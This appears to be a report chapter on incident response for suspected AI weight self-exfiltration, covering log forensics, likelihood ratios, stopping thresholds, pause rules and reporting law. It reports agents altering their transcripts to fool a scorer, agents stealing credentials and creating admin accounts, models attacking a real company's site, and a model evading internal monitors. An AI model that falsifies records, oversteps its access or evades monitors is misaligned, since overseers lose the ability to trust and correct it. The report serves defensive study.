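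A connection's duration gives a second check on how much data it could have carried, and this check doesn't depend on the recorded byte count. The invented 02:14 connection, a smaller transfer than this 40-megabyte burst, lasted nine seconds, and the monitor recorded three megabytes. Even if that figure was badly wrong, at one gigabit a second the connection could have carried at most 1.1 gigabytes in that time, about a tenth of a percent of a terabyte.

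If the responder has counted only a small transfer, a full copy of the weights probably did not leave in that traffic. But the weights could have left in many pieces, by another route or from another machine, and some network equipment records only a sample of the traffic. The responder should therefore add up, over days or weeks, all traffic to the same destination and all traffic that left the systems holding the weights.

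The test also doesn't clear the agent of other misconduct, because forty megabytes can contain thousands of passwords. The signing key that agents sent out of OpenAI's package server would have been far too small to trigger a volume alarm. A stolen key can also give an agent, or anyone else who finds it, access to the weights later. Responders should therefore write "full copy of the weights unlikely" on the ticket and keep it open until someone knows what the transfer contained.

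### The signals practitioners named

In a June 2026 study, Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. Among technical traces, the interviewees had most confidence in network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models. An agent whose model runs on such a company's servers has to contact those servers for every step of its reasoning. One cybersecurity director called watching this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

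That advice suits an outside observer better than a developer's on-call responder, because thousands of permitted agents produce the same traffic inside a company that builds models. A model that had copied itself to its own hardware also wouldn't need to contact a provider, so this signal would miss a successful self-exfiltration.

The three experts who assessed behaviour preferred to look for signs in a system's output. One is over-thoroughness, when a system does far more than its goal requires. Another is a mismatch between ability and aim, such as an attack on a trivial target with the skill expected of government hackers. They considered timing the least reliable sign, because a system can easily imitate human working hours and may also match them by chance.

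Other interviewees mentioned unapproved hardware, sudden increases in the use of specialised chips, and requests to services the system had never used. One suggested looking for an agent that runs much more code while saving less of its work. Misuse of computing power was also an early sign at Alibaba, where the firewall flagged apparent cryptocurrency mining.

The main weakness of the behavioural assessments for triage is that the experts mostly compared autonomous AI with people who misuse AI. A stuck retry loop also does far more than its task requires, and a software update may contact a new service. The mismatch between ability and aim is normal in a cybersecurity test, where a very capable model attacks an invented company. These signals are more useful for choosing which activity to investigate than for ruling out a fault.

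The study came out before the July disclosures, and its ratings rest on expert judgement rather than tests. An engineer who had worked on security detection told the researchers that years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically had never really succeeded. Another expert said that observers can detect behaviour but not goals. If that is right, judging intent depends heavily on transcripts, which have their own problems.

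### Transcripts that agents altered

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of altered tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In these cases, the transcript contained one command but the machine had run another. The alterations they noticed were small tests. In one, a command that should have returned a certain word returned a different one.

The true share is probably higher, because the investigators' automated search missed several cases, including one involving the agent that set up the main message board. A careful alteration would also be harder to find than a test. At least a fifth of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

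The agents' stated aim in altering their transcripts was to fool an automated scorer, not people. They wrongly believed the scorer would read the transcripts and disqualify them for solving a task in an unintended way. An altered transcript would still mislead a responder who relied on it.

The 7% would be a poor estimate for other agents, because the agents studied had long runs and a particular reason to tamper, and they shared the method on their message board. But the figure does show that current agents can falsify the record investigators rely on most.

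The falsified transcripts were still useful because they recorded the steps an agent had to take before it could alter what they showed. A responder who finds these steps can give more weight to the entries before them and check later entries against other logs. The agents also seemed uninterested in changing their written reasoning, so the transcripts may have recorded their reasoning more completely than their actions.

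### Stated reasons and edited reruns

Even a complete, unaltered transcript contains only the reasons the model wrote down. After testing its models' written reasons in several ways, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at each tool result on its own and judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

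Questioning the models was less reliable, because their answers depended on how the researchers asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers told it that no operator would read the reply. When it admitted a chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7%. Claude Opus 4.7 initially said in 75% of cases that it had permission to attack the real company. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted.

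When a responder asks an agent "why did you do that?", the answer is weak evidence of the cause. Sardianos and colleagues would keep such statements in the case file as something to explain, but would never use them to establish what caused what.

The edited reruns that changed Anthropic's judgement are a more direct test of a model's stated reason. If the model really acted because it thought the target was simulated, evidence that the target is real should stop it.

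Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, much as before. When one line explicitly stated that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

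Opus 4.7 seems to have responded much more to evidence about whether it had permission than to evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company's website in about 69% of unedited reruns and 67% of reruns with a registration record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

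A single good outcome can also mislead. Anthropic's research model had stopped in one run, but when researchers reran it from that point for up to ten further actions, it stood down only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic acknowledges that the reruns have limits. They start in the middle of an incident, so a model may just continue what it was already doing. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. In longer reruns, another model made up the tools' responses, and language models scored many of the results. Anthropic also used methods meant to read a model's internal activity. Their output suggested that Mythos 5 may have had doubts it didn't write down, but such output can be fabricated, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive.

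A model's account of its actions can mislead monitoring software as well as a human reader. The monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged far more of the actions once researchers removed the model's reasoning.

But removing the reasoning isn't always better. The same monitor would have flagged the research model's incident, but probably only because that model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results in that transcript. A company could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and have a person read the cases where the results differ.

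### Records outside the agent's reach

A record is much stronger evidence when the agent could not have changed it. Sardianos and colleagues write that "the record is produced by the suspects". Some of OpenAI's agents realised that they could edit or delete the logs inside their own containers, but correctly concluded that these weren't the main record.

Investigators had this problem long before AI agents. Casey describes a murder case from 1995 in which a suspect's alibi depended on when someone had last changed the settings of a network device. The device had no clock and took its time from a computer that the suspect controlled. Investigators hadn't collected that computer, so nobody could tell whether the time was false.

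Casey grades evidence from C0 to C6, according to how well it fits an explanation and how hard it is to tamper with. A single source that is easy to tamper with gets C2. Several independent sources that fit the explanation well and are much harder to tamper with get C4. Evidence gets C6 if it fits extremely well and nobody can tamper with it without leaving a sign. By this standard, a log inside the sandbox should get no more than C2, even if it is long and detailed.

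At a minimum, five kinds of record should be outside the agent's reach:

- the access log for the weight files, on the storage system;
- flow records from the network boundary;
- records of programs and file access, sent at once from the host to a separate machine;
- the identity system's log of accounts and credentials;
- the transcript, saved by the model service rather than inside the container.

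The first two matter most for self-exfiltration, because together they can show whether anything read the weights and whether the outbound data was large enough to contain them. These records are strong evidence only if the agent has no administrator rights on the systems that keep them. Once agents had such rights on OpenAI's package server, its logs became weak evidence of what the agents had done.

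*HANSARD* would record every model call, tool call, message between agents, change to an agent's memory and task handover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that logs also include inputs, outcomes and the plans an agent rejected. Rejected plans could help establish intent, but they come from the same written reasoning that proved unreliable in Anthropic's cases.

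*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves. One method is to include in each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that a later change breaks the sequence. This protects what is in the log but doesn't prove that the log is complete. *HANSARD* therefore also numbers the entries on each channel. If entry 4,103 follows entry 4,101, an entry is missing, and the gap can trigger an alarm immediately. Numbering can't reveal an action that never went through a monitored channel, because such an action leaves no gap.

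Complete logs can contain personal data and working access tokens, which makes them an attractive target. The agents whose actions they record shouldn't be able to read them.

### Adding up independent findings

Likelihood ratios show how much several findings are worth together. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that an agent is copying out its weights are about 1 to 10,000 before anyone looks at the evidence. The host's log then shows that a program the agent started opened the weight files, which is 50 times more likely if the agent is copying them than if the cause is harmless. A network log shows a large transfer to an unknown account, which is 20 times more likely. If the findings are independent, the responder multiplies:

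$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 50 \times 20 = \frac{1}{10}$$

Odds of 1 to 10 are a probability of one in 11, or about 9%, so the suspicion is still probably wrong even though two strong findings have raised its odds a thousandfold.

Now suppose both findings came from one log, which sometimes attributes another program's activity to the agent. For simplicity, assume that a real copy always produces both findings. The ratios of 50 and 20 then mean that harmless cases produce the first finding 2% of the time and the second 5% of the time. If the findings were independent, one harmless case in 1,000 would produce both. But if the log's fault produces both in 1% of harmless cases, they appear together about ten times as often, and the combined ratio falls from 1,000 to about 96.

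| How the two findings are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the agent is copying its weights |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 1,000 | 9% |
| One fault produces both in 1% of harmless cases | 96 | 1% |
| The second only repeats the first | 50 | 0.5% |
| The log would contain both whatever happened | 1 | 0.01% |

Even a fault that affects only one harmless case in a hundred removes most of the second finding's value. Before multiplying, the responder should trace each finding to the program that first recorded it.

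Such a ratio is also easy to read backwards, a mistake Casey warns against. After the first finding alone, the chance that this case is harmless is still 99.5%, not the 2% of harmless cases in which the finding appears.

Likelihood ratios are hard to measure. To show that a finding appears in no more than 2% of harmless cases, a company would need about 150 independent harmless cases in which it never appeared. For comparison, a confirmation from Amazon's investigating agent multiplied the odds by only 3.6. When a company has no such data, a rough range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number.

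Evidence can also lower the odds. Suppose a closer look at the traffic shows that only 40 megabytes were sent out, and that a total this small is 500 times less likely if the agent copied out all its weights than if it did not. The odds that it copied them all out then fall from 1:10 to 1:5,000. The same 40 megabytes would hardly change the odds that the agent had sent out passwords, so the responder needs a separate calculation for each kind of harm.

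If the total had instead matched the size of the weights, the next step would be to find a third source that neither the agent nor the company's own logging could have affected, such as the records kept by the destination server's operator. If those records confirmed the transfer and the account, and that was another 20 times more likely under the harmful explanation, the odds would rise from 1:10 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%.

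## When to stop a system before the cause is known

Stopping the agent may be the better choice even when the suspicion of self-exfiltration has only a 9% chance of being right. Interrupting a harmless run wastes some time, whereas the developer may never recover a copy of the weights from someone else's server. The responder therefore has to weigh how much harm each mistake would do as well as how likely it is.

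### The stopping threshold

Let $F$ be the cost of stopping a harmless system, and $M$ the harm that a stop would have prevented in a genuine case that responders ignore. If the probability of a genuine case is $p$, stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$ and carrying on has an expected cost of $pM$. Stopping is cheaper when

$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If $M$ is 1,000 times $F$, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The 9% suspicion is about ninety times higher. Even an unexamined alert at the invented company, with its 0.9% chance of being genuine, is well above the threshold. At this ratio, the company should stop every run that raises an alert. Its 1,000 needless stops a month would cause a loss of $1{,}000F$, compared with $9{,}000F$ from ignoring the nine genuine cases.

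Nobody can measure $M$ that precisely, so it is often easier to turn the formula round. Stopping pays if a missed case is more than $(1-p)/p$ times as bad as a needless stop:

| Chance that the case is genuine | How many times worse a missed case must be |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 0.9% | 111 |
| 9% | 10 |
| 67% | 0.5 |

At 9%, a manager only has to agree that losing the weights would be more than ten times as bad as interrupting a run.

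$M$ includes only harm that a stop can still prevent. If most of the weights have already left and stopping would prevent a tenth of the harm, $M$ falls from $1{,}000F$ to $100F$ and the threshold rises to about 1%.

### When the size of the harm is uncertain

If $M$ is uncertain, the formula uses its average. Suppose a genuine case has a 90% chance of causing a loss of $100F$ and a 10% chance of causing a loss of $10{,}000F$. The average is $1{,}090F$, so the threshold is about 0.09%. A responder who used only the more likely figure would set the threshold at 1%, about eleven times too high.

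Most of that average comes from the unlikely disaster, which makes the method easy to abuse. Adding a 1% chance of losing $1{,}000{,}000F$ raises the average above $10{,}000F$, and the company would then stop runs for almost any alert. There are no confirmed cases of self-exfiltration to check such a guess against. A company should at least agree on its estimates before an alert arrives, when nobody has a particular run to defend.

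### When waiting brings evidence

Suppose a half-hour check would establish the cause for certain, and a genuine case would do harm $L$ in the meantime. Waiting has an expected cost of $pL$, so stopping at once is better only when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+L}$$

If 1% of the harm happens during the check, $L$ is $10F$ and the threshold for an immediate stop is 9%. If all of the harm happens during the check, the threshold returns to 0.1%.

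A company can give its responders time to investigate by limiting the speed of outgoing traffic. Over a fast link, the larger Qwen model's weights could leave within minutes, long before the check ends. If a full copy takes more than two hours, less than a quarter of the weights leaves in half an hour, and part of a model is worth much less than all of it.

A real check is also sometimes wrong. If it wrongly clears one in 20 genuine cases, waiting risks another 5% of the remaining harm, or about $50F$. This lowers the threshold for stopping at once from 9% to about 1.7%.

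### When false stops weaken later responses

Needless stops can add to alert fatigue. Suppose each one lowers the chance that staff act on a later genuine alert by $\delta$, and the company expects $g$ genuine cases while the effect lasts. The full cost of a needless stop is then

$$F' = F + g\,\delta\,M$$

If there are nine genuine cases, $M$ is $1{,}000F$ and each needless stop causes a loss of 0.01 percentage points, then $F'$ is $1.9F$ and the threshold almost doubles, to 0.19%.

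Since the extra loss grows with $M$, a greater possible harm no longer lowers the threshold towards zero. In this example, the threshold can't fall below about 0.09%, however large $M$ becomes. The interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that repeated false alarms affect analysts, but they don't give an estimate of $\delta$.

Automatic stops don't depend on anyone's attention, but a person usually decides whether to restart the system and may wrongly dismiss the alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem in the review of training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Automated checks warned of faults such as tasks on which a model could cheat. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't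 blame fatigue, but it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### What each mistake costs

The most visible loss from stopping a system is computing time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to 28 August. Both pauses followed a real incident and gave engineers time to improve security, so they are a poor guide to the losses from one false alarm. Pausing a single evaluation for an hour would waste far less computing time.

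Monitoring uses computing power even when it raises no alerts. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, though this varies widely between workloads.

Users can lose work as well. OpenAI's model Astra has a monitor that can stop a customer's agent if its actions may be unauthorised. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, but doesn't say how often. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, users can sometimes review a paused chat and let it continue, but a conversation that the monitor stops in the API cannot resume, even if the customer quickly recognises a false positive.

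Stopping a system hastily can also destroy evidence that the stop was unnecessary. A program's memory may contain the only record of an unfinished retry, and shutting down the machine erases it. Responders may then never learn what caused the alert, and will have to start again if it returns.

If a company announces an escape and later finds that it was a retry, it has alarmed people needlessly, and staff may be slower to believe its next warning. Reassuring the public too early is also risky, because the company may have to withdraw its statement, as Anthropic did with its July account of what its models had believed. None of these OpenAI documents quantifies lost evidence, mistaken announcements or damaged trust.

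The July incident, two weeks after OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue, is the clearest example of the harm from missing a genuine case. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In the first hours of 20 July alone, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents. The company also began rebuilding the compromised cluster, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

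These losses don't provide a value of $M$ for self-exfiltration, since OpenAI reports no weights leaving.

### Stopping in stages

Responders rarely have to choose between doing nothing and shutting everything down. They can begin with steps that are cheap and easy to undo:

| Step | Cost if the alert is false | Can staff undo it? | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outgoing traffic | Permitted transfers fail | Yes, within minutes | Leaves programs and memory in place, but breaks open connections |
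| Suspend the machine and copy its memory, disk and logs | The run loses time | Usually, although outside services may have stopped waiting | Preserves the most |
| Revoke credentials | Other programs that share them stop working | Only by issuing new ones | Loses little if staff first record what each credential could reach |
| Shut down and rebuild | The run loses unsaved work | Staff can restart the job, but not recover what was in memory | Erases the memory, and rebuilding usually erases the disk too |

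If responders suspect that a key has been stolen, they should revoke it without waiting for the memory copy to finish, because suspending a machine doesn't disable a key that an agent has already sent elsewhere. A block on outgoing traffic also has to include shared services. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then reached it through the shared package server.

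The threshold formula applies to each step separately. Suppose a full shutdown costs $F$, blocking traffic costs a hundredth of that, and a missed case costs $1{,}000F$. If the block would prevent 95% of the harm, it is worthwhile when the chance of a genuine case exceeds about 1 in 95,000. Almost any alert that a person takes seriously would meet that threshold.

Once the block is in place, a shutdown can prevent only the remaining $50F$ of harm, so the probability needed to justify it rises from 0.1% to about 2%. The ordinary alert, with a 0.9% chance of being genuine, then justifies the block but not the shutdown, while the 9% suspicion justifies both. These figures hold only if the block works. If responders find that the agent has another way out, the 0.1% threshold applies again.

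OpenAI's staff first moved to stop the evaluation runs, starting on the afternoon of 19 July. The next day they prevented the evaluation from running at all and at first blocked all outgoing traffic from that research environment's workloads. They also rebuilt machines they knew were compromised. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone copied those machines' memory before rebuilding them.

Staff removed the files that agents had left in an outside storage account from public view, but preserved them. The files included credentials that helped connect the two investigations. If staff had deleted the files, they might have contained the damage without learning that their own agents had broken into another company.

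### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

Under a rule published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the three teams. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in the system.

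OpenAI's rule reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring anyone who wants to continue an expensive run to show that nothing is wrong. Late logs, disagreement between experts and an unclear transcript become reasons to pause, when they might otherwise have been reasons to carry on. An engineer on call at night no longer has to justify an expensive stop with evidence that nobody has yet.

On 19 July, responders took more than five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the runs. The rule could have saved about five of those hours, but it may not have applied, because OpenAI's August statement describes it only for the company's new monitoring of models. The alert came from a tool that watches for unusual activity in the identity system.

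The meaning of "false positive" matters as much as the time limit. In June, staff correctly traced an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation and let the evaluation continue. Identifying an alert's cause doesn't make it a false positive, so the rule would have required staff to show that the agents were staying within their permitted limits.

OpenAI doesn't specify how certain "conclusively" has to be. If it meant less than a 0.1% chance that the case is genuine, clearing an alert that starts at 0.9% would take evidence about nine times more probable under a harmless explanation than under a real exfiltration. Clearing the 9% suspicion would take evidence about 100 times more probable. A matching request number in two independent logs might be enough to show that a transfer was a retry, but a colleague's recollection that the upload program often retries probably wouldn't be.

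The main drawback is that harmless work stops whenever staff can't clear a false alert within the limit. If a company gets 20 severe alerts a month, all of them false, and staff can clear 15 in time, it pauses five harmless activities. OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts or pauses it has, so outsiders can't tell how much harmless work the rule stops or whether OpenAI's monitors are accurate enough to make the rule practical.

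People facing a deadline may also clear an alert too quickly, especially if a pause would stop their own experiment. A company could reduce that risk by requiring a second person, with no stake in the run, to confirm every false positive.

Even one of the rule's two 30-minute periods is too long for the fastest kind of self-exfiltration. Over the full hour, a ten-gigabit link could carry 18 copies of the larger Qwen model. The rule is better suited to incidents like July's, which developed over days. To stop fast transfers, a company needs a block that takes effect before anyone reads the alert.

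The rule also only works if a monitor raises an alert. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers told it to avoid detection in tests, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors, although other company tests found it less likely to break security restrictions.

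### Who decides, and what should trigger a decision

A pause rule works only if the people on call have the authority and the means to pause a system. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, with a set response for each level of severity. The planned triggers include trying to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and bypassing another organisation's security controls. The message board that a team noticed in May would have counted as unauthorised coordination, even though the agents had built it with credentials OpenAI had given them.

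OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who makes each decision. It is building tools that can stop every evaluation of a certain type or every run of a certain agent. Stopping hundreds of agents one by one could take longer than the investigation. The company wants its software to be able to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page.

Under Anthropic's published procedure, a classifier stops the agent before a person becomes involved. The company built it after the July incidents to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

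When the classifier recognises an action, this reduces the harm done while waiting to almost nothing. A false positive usually stops only one task, because the other runs continue. But those runs may be attempting the same action, so a person still has to decide whether to stop them too. OpenAI's rule takes longer to stop the action but can pause the whole activity. The two approaches would work well together, with an automatic block on the individual action and a deadline for deciding whether to pause the rest.

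Stopping agents during training may also teach a model to avoid whatever triggers the stop. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training so that training would not reward models for evading it. The company also asks outside organisations that test its less restricted models to monitor each run against a written scope and end any run that goes beyond it.

OpenAI gives customers much the same default as it gives its own staff. When its monitor pauses a chat and the user can't tell whether continuing is right, OpenAI advises leaving the task stopped.

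### Reporting while the cause is uncertain

A company may have to notify a government before it knows the cause. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for this in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code commit to these deadlines for an initial report:

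| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline after the company learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

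The reporting duty applies when a company establishes that its model caused the event or suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". The code's glossary doesn't define that phrase as a probability. A 9% suspicion might qualify, but a 0.1% suspicion surely wouldn't, so a company can have good reason to stop a system well before it has to report anything.

The code's definition of exfiltration is broader than the strict definition of self-exfiltration. It includes "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage, whether by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. An agent copying weights to another machine inside the company could therefore count. Responders also don't need to know whether an agent or an intruder took the weights before treating the event as exfiltration.

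The first report can leave the root cause analysis for later, but it has to cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the response, to the best of the company's knowledge, and record what the company doesn't yet know. Companies update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and submit a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the code, reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier to report a suspicion that may prove false.

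California's law, SB 53, covers fewer events. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and carries fines of up to $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

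Under this law, the exfiltration of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's copying itself to an outside server without hurting anyone would not meet that condition. It could still be reportable if the model had deceived its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it is excluded.

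The California deadline also starts with discovery, but the law lacks the European wording about reasonable suspicion. A developer that is still working out whether a fault or an agent caused the event could argue that it hasn't yet discovered an incident. It can report early and amend the report later, but the law doesn't clearly require it to.

Another provision of SB 53 may affect triage more. It requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a company put a 30-minute pause rule in that framework, breaking the rule could violate the law. This makes such promises more credible but also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

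The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that says the cause is unknown and explains what it has ruled out has less to correct later than one that announces a harmless fault on the first day.

IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* finds no federal requirement for American developers to report on internal models or incidents. California's reports are exempt from public records requests, but the state's first annual summary, with anonymised totals, is due on 1 January 2027. A sandbox escape that injured nobody may not appear in that summary because the state law's definition is so narrow.
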